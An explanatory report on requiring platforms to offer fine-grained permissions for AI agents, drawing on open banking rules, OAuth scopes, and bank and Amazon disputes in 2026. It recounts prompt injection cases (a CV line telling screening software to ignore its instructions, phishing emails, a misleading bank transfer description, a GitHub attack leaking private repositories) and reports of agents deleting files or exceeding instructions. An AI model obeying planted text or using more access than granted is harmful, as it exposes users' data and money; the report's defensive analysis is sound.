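# Requiring platforms by law to offer fine-grained permissions for AI agents: lessons from open banking

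## What is a fine-grained permission, and why does it matter for AI agents?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions in other systems, such as sorting a mailbox, booking a restaurant or paying an invoice. To work in someone's account, an agent needs the account holder's permission and technical access from the company that runs the account. A fine-grained permission sets detailed limits on what data the agent may see, what actions it may take, the sums and recipients involved, how long it has and how many times it may act. A broad permission covers a whole category, such as "email" or "payments".

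Whether the law should require large platforms to offer fine-grained permissions is now a practical question, because a 2026 EU decision on Google's Android operating system and a bill in the US Congress, the AI AGENT Act, both deal with how agents access platforms. The main precedent is open banking, the rules and industry arrangements under which banks give other firms access to accounts at the customer's request. Open banking and the newer proposals rest on the same few ideas from computer security.

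### Passwords, interfaces and tokens

Authentication means proving who you are, usually with a password and perhaps a code sent to a phone. Authorisation means deciding what a person or program may do. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines it more precisely as determining whether a given actor may perform a given action on a given resource. People rarely notice the difference at their own bank, because once they have logged in they may do nearly anything with their own money. The difference matters when someone else acts for them. A password doesn't limit what its user can do, so a program that logs in with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can.

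In screen scraping, a program logs in with the customer's own credentials and reads or operates the pages that people normally use. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for giving programs limited access, lists the problems that password sharing causes. The outside firm has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the customer cannot limit how long the access lasts or which data it covers. To cut off one firm, the customer must change the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any of the firms exposes everything the password protects.

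The alternative starts with an interface (often called an "API"), which lets one program request data or actions from another without going through the screen a person uses. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos a customer keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends her to a login page that the photo site trusts. She logs in and approves the request there, so the printing service never sees her password. The printing service then receives an access token, a string of characters that stands for a scope and a lifetime. The scope limits what the token allows, such as viewing photos. Each time the printing service wants a photo, it presents the token, and the photo site checks it before releasing the photo. If she later withdraws the permission, which is called revocation, the token stops working, but her password and other connected services are unaffected.

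The photo site checks the token, so the token's limits hold even if the program carrying it has bugs or is designed to exceed them.

A scope can still be very wide. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 extension to Hardt's standard, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell note that ordinary scopes can express a request to read someone's profile but not a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. Their extension adds a structured format for such requests. One sample request is for permission to start, check on and cancel a single payment of €123.50 to a named merchant at a stated account number. The customer sees and approves those details, and the bank's systems then enforce them.

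### What makes an agent different from an ordinary app

Ordinary apps need permissions too, and for many of them a broad scope does little harm. The developer of a budgeting app writes its behaviour in advance, such as fetching the balance every night and drawing a chart. Even if its token allows more, the app contains no code that would use the extra access, at least until someone breaks into it or the developer becomes dishonest.

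An agent works out its steps as it goes. Suppose a user asks one to find this month's electricity bill in their email and pay it from their bank account. Consumer products already aim at such errands. Katie Paul reported in September 2026 that Meta had built its new personal agent, Muse, to connect to people's apps, including email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. To pay the electricity bill, an agent might search for the word "electricity", open several messages, follow a link to the supplier's site, or mistake an old reminder for the current bill. Ibrahim and Li argue that developers cannot fully specify an agent's behaviour beforehand, and that agents can take actions nobody listed when the user approved the scope.

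Agents also do not reliably limit themselves to the least power a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than the task required in more than 30% of cases. The systems that agents run in seldom correct for this because, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most current agents get all of a tool's permissions whenever they get access to the tool.

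The other difference is that text an agent reads can make it follow someone other than its user. Planting such text is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses software to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the software to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the software may comply. Such attacks can work because a language model receives its user's request and the document it is reading as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness. Developers can make such attacks harder, but a user should assume that some will succeed.

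An inbox is an unusually exposed place to send an agent because any stranger can put text in it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes messages found by the security firm Barracuda that were written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. Later the same month, another vendor, Sublime Security, reported an invoice fraud campaign that included prompt injection aimed at email agents. Bank data can carry the same kind of text. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found in a test that the description attached to a €0.02 transfer could mislead the assistant inside a bank's own app.

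### Three ways to let the agent pay the bill

Say the bill is for €84. The user could give the agent their email and bank passwords. The agent could then log in as the user, read years of correspondence, add new payees and empty a savings account. Because many websites send password resets by email, it could also get into the user's other accounts. To the bank, the agent looks like the customer. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on large US banks, describes banks finding agents at work inside accounts under customers' own logins, which most banks' terms forbid. Many of the banks could not determine whether the customer had directed the activity, and some sources described agents that appeared to act independently of their instructions. These reports come from unnamed people, and Morgan Stanley told Axios it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But even if the reports are wrong,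 banks would still have difficulty telling agent from customer, because the agent uses the customer's login.

Suppose instead that the user connects the agent through the two companies' interfaces and approves "read and send email" and "make payments". The user shares no passwords, each company can see that a program is acting, and the user can revoke either permission without affecting the other. These are real improvements, but the agent still has access to every message and the whole balance just to pay €84.

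An agent with broad access can do harm by mistake or because someone attacks it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recalls that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw had deleted files from her computer after she gave it access to her email. Parkinson and colleagues give an example of an attack on GitHub, where programmers keep code in folders called repositories. With an older, broad type of token, a coding assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open problems listed in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. Someone showed how the extra access can be exploited by planting an instruction in a public repository that made an agent read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that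 only allowed reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

The equivalent in the user's inbox would be an email telling the agent to forward the last six months of bank correspondence or to settle an "overdue balance" with some other company, both of which a broad permission allows.

Now suppose the user grants much narrower permissions. The agent may read messages from the electricity company that arrived this month. It may then make one payment of up to €90, before Friday, to the account the user paid last time. After that both permissions lapse. The hidden email can still mislead the agent, but the agent cannot forward mail or pay anyone else. It can still make mistakes within these limits, such as paying a bill the user has already settled, or finding no bill because the company bills through a contractor with a different address.

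How well a narrow permission protects the user depends largely on who supplies the payment details. If the payee comes from the user's own payment history, a forged bill with a new account number can't redirect the payment. If the user instead approves an account number that the agent copied from a forged bill in an email, the €84 will go to a thief, however narrow the permission is.

Narrow permissions also take up the user's time. Next month's electricity bill may be €97, which is over the limit, so the payment will be blocked. Parkinson and colleagues note the same problem in their GitHub case, where the user's next task needs permission to write code and the one after that may need another repository. If every extension triggers a request, people tend to approve the requests without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved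 93% of permission prompts, which could mean that nearly all the requests were sensible or that people had stopped reading them. A sensible user might therefore authorize more than a single payment, such as up to €120 once a month to the electricity company until further notice. That permission is still fine-grained, and it rules out almost everything an attacker would want.

### The ways to narrow a permission

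The electricity example uses most of the limits available. Set out in full, with the broad grant beside the narrow one, they look like this:

| What the limit concerns | Broad grant | Narrow grant for the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole mailbox | This month's messages from the electricity company |
| Action | Read, send and delete email; any kind of payment | Read email; make a payment |
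| Amount | Whatever the account holds | At most €90 |
| Recipient | Anyone | The electricity company's known account |
| Time | Until the user revokes it | Until Friday |
| Number of uses | No limit | One payment |
| Passing it on | Any other agent | No other agent, or only the payment step |

The last row covers delegation between agents, an issue ordinary apps seldom raise. An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which may hand part of that to a third. Ibrahim and Li argue that authority should shrink at each step, a property that security researchers call attenuation. If the user's agent passes the payment to a specialist payments agent, the specialist should be allowed to pay only the named payee, up to the €90 limit, and should have no access to the mailbox.

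Limits can also combine in ways a user would not expect. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a request that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so a program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate requests. Under the same rule, a bank customer who wants an agent to view their current and savings accounts, but pay only from the current account, needs two grants. One grant listing both accounts and both actions would let the agent spend the savings.

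*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), separates actions by whether they can be undone, and argues that a financial trade or an email to an outsider calls for stricter controls than a draft. On that view, the limits on the amount and the recipient matter most in the electricity task. The limit on data probably matters as much, because a user can't take back a leaked message.

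David C reports a stricter rule of thumb from a discussion between two software developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can write to the user's inbox, so an agent that has read the inbox should have no more power over the bank account than a stranger has. Taken literally, this rule forbids the electricity task, in which the agent reads mail and then pays a bill. Permission to pay only one known payee, up to a small sum, is a compromise between following the rule and getting the bill paid.

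### Letting agents in, and letting users set limits

None of this obliges a bank or a mail provider to offer anything. A law could impose either of two duties, which people often run together. An access mandate is a legal duty to let authorised third parties in. A granularity mandate is a legal duty to let the user limit a third party's access in specified detail. For the electricity bill:

- Access mandate: the bank must let the agent the user has chosen make payments from the account.
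- Granularity mandate: the bank must let the user confine that agent to one payment of at most €90 to the electricity company before Friday.

A bank could comply with the access mandate by offering a single on/off permission for payments. Users could then let an agent make payments, but only with full spending power. A granularity mandate would not be enough by itself either, because a bank that refuses all agents has no access to subdivide into finer permissions.

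Mills reports that most American banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access for agents, which fits neither description. Read-only access is a real limit and fairly safe, but the bank chooses it for every customer, and an agent restricted to it cannot pay bills.

Some agent makers let users limit what an agent can do. Muse's permissions can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios. Such settings help, but if a bank's interface recognises only one broad payments scope, the bank will carry out any payment that arrives with a valid token, whatever limits the user set in the agent. The user then relies on the agent maker's software to keep the agent within those limits, even if an email has misled it. If the bank enforces the limits itself, it can refuse payments that exceed them.

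## How do AI agents reach people's accounts today?

In late 2026, agents access people's accounts either through the interfaces that platforms offer to outside programs or by operating the web pages and app screens meant for people. A platform can limit what an agent does through an interface by attaching a scope to its access token, but it has no comparable way to limit what a logged-in browser may do. In autumn 2026, Amazon and several large American banks responded by blocking agents that used the pages and screens meant for people.

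### Official interfaces and connectors

Meta's agent Muse uses an official route for its financial features. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Muse users can link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other firms' apps. Muse can then see balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details, and give advice based on this data. In August 2026 Scalable Capital, a German bank, let agents do more by opening its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These assistants can analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan and, with the user's approval, place trades, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money.

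Many agents reach such interfaces through connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for linking AI models to outside tools and data. A small program called a server sits between the agent and the platform and gives the agent a list of tools, such as "search messages" or "create draft". The agent picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server sends the request to the platform's interface with the user's access token.

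This arrangement allows limits in two places, the connector's tools and the token's scope. A connector's developer can leave out the "send" tool, so the agent has no ordinary way to send mail even if the token permits it. But that limit disappears if the developer adds the tool in an update or someone steals the token. Protection then depends on the token's scope, which can be only as narrow as the available scopes allow.

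### What users can and cannot separate

Google, Microsoft and the social network X each publish the scopes that an outside program can request. The table shows some of the main ones listed in their developer documentation in 2025. The companies may have added narrower scopes since.

| Service | What a user can grant separately | What comes bundled together |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Reading mail; sending mail; seeing only headers and labels | Archiving a message and sending mail; writing drafts and sending them |
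| Google Drive | Access to all files; access only to files the user picks or the app creates | Reading a picked file and editing it |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Seeing basic details without the text; reading; changing; sending | Moving a message and deleting it |
| X | Reading posts; publishing posts; reading direct messages; sending them | Publishing posts and deleting them; all direct-message conversations |

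A Gmail user who wants an agent to archive messages must grant a permission that also lets it read all their mail and send messages in their name. The user might prefer to have the agent write drafts, then check and send them personally, but the permission to create drafts also covers sending. Microsoft's permission to read and change mail does not include sending, but it lets the agent permanently delete messages, which Google's archiving permission does not allow. Each company separates something that the other bundles, so neither bundle appears to be technically necessary.

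The gap is widest for limits on content. None of the mail scopes in the table lets the user name a sender, a recipient, a date range or a number of messages. Neither service therefore offers the narrow grant for the electricity bill, which covered this month's messages from one company, and an agent that needs one email gets access to the whole mailbox. A user can forward the electricity company's mail to a second mailbox and connect the agent only to that one, but most people won't.

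The gap is much smaller for files. Google Drive's per-file scope is close to what an agent should have, and Microsoft lets an organisation's administrator limit an app to chosen SharePoint sites, the shared spaces where companies keep documents. Google has built something similar for mail, where add-ons that run inside Gmail can request access to only the message the user has open. This works because a person chooses the message by opening it, but an agent searching an inbox unattended needs a rule for which messages it may open. Writing such rules is harder than offering a file picker, though mail programs have let people filter by sender for decades.

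### Agents that use the screen

Where no interface exists, or the interface does too little, an agent can use the website itself. The best-documented case is Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Comet's assistant shops on Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads pages like any other browser. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Agents can also use a phone by reading the screen and tapping through apps, although on Android Google has reserved some of the deeper features for its own assistant, Gemini.

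An agent in a logged-in Amazon account has no scope limiting its access, so it can reach past orders, saved addresses and stored cards. Some agent makers protect the password. Meta, for example, says that anything a user shares with Muse goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. This lowers the risk that the agent leaks the password, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in.

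Platforms also have trouble telling whether a person or an agent is using an account. Amazon complained in September that Muse does not identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta is working with Sierra, which makes customer service AI, on Poppy, a protocol that personal agents would use to identify themselves and get the customer's permission. Poppy would make it easier for platforms to recognise agents, but platforms would still decide whether to let them in and with what limits.

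### The banks' restrictions of October 2026

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on October 13 that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. A spokesperson told Fortune that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some credential-sharing services that let agents move money (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). JPMorgan also said it was working on a safer way for agents to connect.

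Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the same month that the brokerage was blocking unauthorised agents too. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes him as saying that he gets a daily count of the blocks and that "it's not many". That is some evidence that few people were sending agents into their brokerage accounts, although the count can only include agents that Schwab recognised.

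These statements are on the record, but the more alarming claims come from unnamed people in Mills's October 22 report. It named Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan as banks trying to contain the risk, but did not say that each had confirmed an incident in a customer's account. It also said that some agents had contacted bank call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A day later, two unnamed people told reporters that major banks were blocking agents, and one person said that Morgan Stanley had shut them out of its platforms. The blocking is therefore well established, but the claim that agents acted against their users' instructions is not. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) adds that banks are rewriting their terms of service to ban such agents.

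The customer may bear the loss when an agent gets a payment wrong. American banks generally have to refund unauthorised electronic transfers from consumer accounts. But a person in the banking industry told reporters that a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the agent the login. JPMorgan's executives also warned that customers could be liable for an agent's unwanted actions. The law is unsettled, and financial services lawyers expect the use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

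At least one bank is giving agents access through an official route that it controls. Morgan Stanley at Work, the division that runs employee stock plans, is opening two of its platforms to its corporate clients' own agents so that the agents can retrieve information, The American Bazaar reported in 2026, citing CNBC.

### What American law lets a platform refuse

Outside banking, few American rules require platforms to let in other people's software, and platforms can set most of the conditions for access in their terms of service. Rinehart (2026) notes in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* that eBay has banned "buy-for-me agents" in its user agreement, while Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, requires a human to review the purchase. Amazon has repeatedly changed the file that tells automated programs which of its pages to avoid.

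Someone who breaks such terms may have their account blocked or be sued for breach of contract. Platforms have also invoked a stronger law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the federal anti-hacking statute. It prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and allows both criminal penalties and civil claims. To bring a civil claim, the company must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

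Until 2026 the leading precedent favoured platforms. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's accounts on several social networks, using Facebook logins that its users had willingly provided. It carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have agreed to it, and that continuing after such a letter is unauthorised access, as the law firm Jones Day explained in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On that reasoning, a platform could also bar an AI agent that a user had authorised.

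Amazon used this argument when it sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon also accused Perplexity of refusing to stop when asked. A district court found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit put that order on hold in March 2026 and threw it out on August 4. Wilson Sonsini, in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), calls the August decision the first federal appeals ruling on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

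The ruling depends on who accessed Amazon's servers. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person, and they wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon, because Comet runs on the shopper's computer and the shopper's browser requests the pages. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but the judges held that this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent.

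The ruling is a narrow win for agents. The judges limited their holding to this law and the facts before them, and said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents. An agent that runs its browser on its maker's own servers would contact the platform directly, which looks more like the Power Ventures case. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court did not overturn that case. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that an agent's maker could become the responsible party by doing more of the work itself, and that nobody knows how much work would be enough. Goldman also raises the possibility that Amazon might sue shoppers if they are the ones accessing its site.

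The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could be important because the August ruling rested on the court's understanding of what Perplexity's servers do.

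Amazon also began blocking Muse the evening before the new complaint, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a notice that unauthorised agents break Amazon's terms. The August ruling had made it harder to treat an agent's visit as hacking, but it did not require Amazon to serve the agent.

### Protecting customers or protecting a market

Platforms' stated reasons for refusing agents are mostly about security, and some are strong. If a bank cannot tell an agent from its customer, it cannot easily spot a thief either. Rinehart adds that anyone can copy an agent and run many at once on systems built for people shopping at human speed. Other evidence is less relevant. Hong's article cites a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Criminals were using those agents, and blocking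 a customer's bill-paying assistant would not have stopped them.

Platforms also have commercial reasons to refuse agents. McKinsey estimated in October 2025 that banks could lose up to $170 billion in profits if they failed to adapt to customers' use of agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Much of the risk comes from money in low-interest accounts, because an agent could tell customers how much they would gain by moving it. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warns that customers may start opening their agent instead of their bank's app. Banks have also sought to charge outside firms for access to customer data, which gives them another reason to prefer routes they control. Wurster's explanation for Schwab's blocks, that he wants control over "authentication and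 the experience", includes both security and commercial motives.

Amazon's motives are similarly mixed. Its complaints that Muse hides its identity and stores credentials concern security, but its objection that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages is about losing influence over what people buy. Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that platforms making such refusals are using their power to keep rivals out, citing Salesforce, which changed its terms so that AI search companies such as Glean could not use data from its messaging service Slack. Boulos also has an interest, since he works for Imbue, which makes tools for agents. Companies' positions also depend on whose platform is involved. Meta wants Muse to shop on Amazon, while the European Commission is investigating Meta for restricting other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

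Checking whether a company offers a safer route to the same task helps to separate the two motives. JPMorgan offers one for reading data and says it is working on more. Scalable Capital's approvals show that a bank can let agents trade without letting them withdraw money. Amazon, by contrast, asked Meta to remove it from Muse altogether. Its spokesperson argued that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. A company that holds that view could keep refusing even an agent that identified itself, stored no passwords and accepted tight limits.

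The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas propose a right to use agents that would meet some of the security objections. As Rinehart summarises it, the agent would have to work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself, and collect no more data than the purchase needs. Rinehart thinks this right is premature because it would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. Rinehart also notes that most retailers have not followed eBay. Etsy, Target, Walmart and others helped Google develop a shared protocol for shopping agents.

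The proposed right would require platforms to let agents in. An agent using the customer's own login could shop legally and still have full access to the account, because none of the four conditions lets the customer set a spending cap or restrict the agent to one order.

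## How did open banking law open up the banks, and how does a permission work?

Since 2018, the law has required banks in the EU and the UK to give outside firms access to customers' accounts. In the UK, the competition regulator also made the nine largest banks pay for a common technical standard. That standard includes payment permissions with spending caps, which are much closer to the narrow grant for the electricity bill than anything the mail services offer. But the law requires those banks to offer the capped permissions only for transfers between a customer's own accounts, not for paying bills.

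### The EU's duty to let third parties in

The EU duties come from *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), better known as the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so each member state wrote these duties into its own law. The duties apply to every bank or similar firm whose customers can use their payment accounts online.

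PSD2 gives customers a right to use third-party providers, which are outside firms that read account data or start payments with the customer's consent. For example, a budgeting app reads balances and transactions, while a checkout service asks the customer's bank to send money to a shop but never holds the money.

Under European Union law, a bank can't require a provider to sign a contract before giving it access. If it could, it might refuse to sign or ask a price nobody would pay. PSD2 sets no price for access, but unless a bank has objective reasons, it may not treat a payment order sent through a provider worse than one the customer sends directly, including in what it charges. A bank that offers customers free online transfers therefore has little room to charge a provider for the same transfer. Banks must not discriminate against providers' data requests either, although that rule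 doesn't mention charges.

A bank may block a provider only for justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that provider. It must tell the customer why, report the incident to the regulator, and restore access once the reason no longer applies. JPMorgan's refusal to let in agents that use customers' logins would be hard to justify under these rules if the agent's maker had a licence and identified itself.

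In return, providers need a regulator's approval. A firm that starts payments must submit a business plan and a security policy, show that its managers are of good repute, hold at least €50,000 in capital and carry professional indemnity insurance. A firm that only reads data must register and carry insurance, but has no minimum capital requirement.

Providers need the insurance because of how PSD2 divides losses. If a payment leaves the account without the customer's consent, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the order came through a provider. Customers can go to their bank without first working out which firm was at fault. If the provider is liable, it must then compensate the bank. The provider also has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly. In the US, a customer who gave an agent their login may have no claim to a refund.

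PSD2 also bars providers with access from asking for more data than the service needs, using the data for anything else, or changing the amount or payee of a payment. Regulators can punish a firm that breaks these rules, but the rules don't stop a misled agent from requesting the wrong payment.

One part of PSD2 contains a very narrow permission. A firm that has issued a payment card to a bank's customer may ask the bank whether the customer's account holds enough for a purchase. The bank may answer only yes or no. Lawmakers could write that limit into the directive because they knew exactly what the question was for.

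The European Union (2018) added the technical rules in a regulation that has applied since September 2019. Every bank must have at least one interface through which providers can identify themselves, read data and start payments. The bank can build a dedicated interface or let providers use the customer's own online banking. Providers identify themselves with a digital certificate that shows their authorisation number, their regulator and whether they may read data, start payments or both, so even a provider that uses the customer's online banking can't pass as the customer. Amazon accuses Muse of passing as the customer when it browses.

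The same regulation requires banks to give providers the account information that customers see online, except sensitive payment data such as login credentials. When the customer isn't actively asking for data, a provider may fetch it up to four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents. An agent that checks a balance overnight would have to stay within that limit.

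### The UK order and its standards body

The UK duty began as a competition remedy. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that competition was not working properly in current accounts and small-business lending. It wanted to make it easier for customers to compare banks and use new services, so its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* placed special duties on nine banking groups: RBS (now NatWest), Lloyds, Barclays, HSBC, Nationwide, Santander, Danske Bank, Bank of Ireland and AIB. The last three were included for their business in Northern Ireland.

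The nine had to set up and fund a body to write common standards that anyone could use for free. They also had to appoint an independent trustee, approved by the CMA, and follow the trustee's written directions. The body became known as the Open Banking Implementation Entity, or OBIE, and its standard is called Open Banking.

The banks must publish, without restriction, data that isn't about particular customers, such as branch opening times, interest rates and fees. They must also let third parties read a customer's transactions and start payments if the customer explicitly consents. They must do all of this free of charge. The order covers personal current accounts and the business accounts of firms with turnover below £6.5 million, but not savings or credit card accounts.

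The duty to share transactions took effect on 13 January 2018. The UK, then still an EU member, had to implement PSD2 by the same date, so smaller UK banks also had to give providers access to accounts. However, the order didn't require those banks to use the common standard.

The order requires the standard to include a quick way of approving providers, a way for customers to get redress and "standardised permission frameworks". The last of these is the closest either set of rules comes to requiring fine-grained permissions. It requires permissions to follow a common pattern, but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. Out-Law's *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking standards* reported that the CMA was leaving such detail for the banks to coordinate.

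The work took nearly six years. According to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*, the programme was substantially complete in January 2023, when six of the nine banks had met all the requirements.

### A permission to read account data, step by step

Suppose an agent is about to pay the electricity bill, and the user wants it to check first that the account holds enough money and that nobody has already paid the bill. The agent's maker would need to be a registered provider or to work through one. Under Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, the provider would get access as follows:

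1. The user and the provider agree what the provider may see.
2. The provider sends the bank a consent request. It lists named permissions, such as "ReadBalances", and can include an expiry date and a range of dates for the transactions. The bank gives the request a reference number and marks it as awaiting authorisation. The provider can't see any account data yet.
3. The provider sends the user to the bank's own website or app, where the user logs in as usual. The bank shows the request, and the user chooses which accounts it covers and approves or rejects it. A bank can also ask for approval on a separate device, which would suit an agent that runs while the user is away from the screen.
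4. The bank gives the provider an access token linked to that consent.
5. The provider uses the token to ask for a list of the chosen accounts, and then for balances and transactions. The bank must refuse any request that the consent doesn't cover.
6. Access ends when the consent expires or the user revokes it.

The token's scope is just "accounts", and the specific permissions are listed in the consent record that the bank keeps. One sample request in Open Banking's *Account Access Consents* covers only basic account information and balances, while another lists 15 permissions, including direct debits, saved payees and full statements.

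For the electricity bill, the agent needs the balance and the account's recent outgoing payments. The standard separates money coming in from money going out, and basic transaction information from details such as the other party's account and the description. The agent needs the details, because the basic version may not show whether a payment went to the electricity company. It doesn't need incoming payments, and leaving them out is safer because the agent would not normally see the description on an incoming transfer. Such a description misled bunq's assistant in Vissers and Van hamme's test.

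The permission still covers more than the agent needs. The user can choose the dates and the accounts, but can't limit the agent to seeing payments to one company, just as Gmail's scopes can't limit it to emails from one sender. The agent will see every outgoing payment from those accounts in that period.

At the bank, the user can choose which accounts to include but must otherwise accept or reject the request as a whole. Someone who dislikes one of the 15 permissions in the longer sample has to reject all of them and ask the provider for a narrower request. If the provider doesn't set an expiry date, the permission is open-ended, and the bank isn't allowed to add a date.

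The user can revoke access through either the provider or the bank. If they tell the provider, it must stop using the interface and ask the bank to delete the consent as soon as practically possible. If they use the bank's dashboard of connected firms, the bank cancels access, for example by revoking the token. Revoking at the bank is safer if the user no longer trusts the provider, because the bank can cut off access without the provider's cooperation. After the bank cancels access, the provider may ask the user to approve the same consent again.

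### Payments with limits set in advance

For a single payment, the user approves the exact amount and payee with their bank. This is a narrow permission, but the user has to be available each time. With variable recurring payments, the user approves a set of limits once, and the provider can then make payments within them while the user is away.

Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* requires every consent to limit the size of a single payment and the total paid over at least one period, which can be a day, a week, a fortnight, a month, half a year or a year. A consent can combine several period limits, such as £120 a month and £1,000 a year. It can also have start and end dates and name the account to be paid.

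The limits are in a separate consent record because, as Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* notes, there was no standard way to write them into a token's scope. The 2023 extension by Lodderstedt and colleagues now provides one. Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* describes the extension as an evolution of the first open banking consents and reports that several systems already use it, including the one in the United Arab Emirates.

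Open Banking's *VRP Payments under Sweeping Access* (2026) requires the provider to show customers the payee's name and account details, the two maximums, and either the expiry date or a statement that the permission is ongoing. The provider may fill in the limits beforehand but must let the customer change them. The bank then displays all these details again. This gives customers more control than they have over account data, where the standard doesn't require providers to let them edit the list of permissions.

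### The electricity bill, with numbers

For example, on 16 June the user sets up the monthly permission suggested earlier for the electricity company, with a maximum of £120 per payment and £120 per month. The limits are in pounds here because UK open banking payments are in sterling. The payee is the electricity company's account, taken from the user's payment history, and the permission ends on 15 June the following year.

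The user or the provider also has to choose when each month starts. If the limit follows the calendar month, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left. For a consent given on 16 June, half the month remains, so a £120 limit would fall to £60 for June, and the bank would refuse an £84 bill. If months run from the date of the consent, as the table assumes, the full £120 is available from 16 June to 15 July.

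| Date | What the agent tries to pay | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | £84 to the electricity company for the June bill | Pays it, leaving £36 for the month |
| 2 July | £84 to the same company, after mistaking a reminder for a new bill | Refuses, because the month's total would be £168 |
| 9 July | £30 to the same company for a "late fee" invented in a forged email | Pays it, because the month's total is only £114 |
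| 20 July | £97 to the same company for the July bill | Pays it, because a new month began on 16 July |
| 22 July | £20 to an account number in a forged bill | Refuses, because the payee doesn't match |
| 20 January | £131 to the same company for a cold month | Refuses, because the payment is over £120 |

If a payment would break one of the set limits, the bank must return an error identifying that limit, according to Open Banking's *Domestic VRPS*. The agent can then tell the user that January's bill was £11 over the maximum. The provider can't raise the limit on the existing consent, so the user has to approve a new consent or pay that bill separately.

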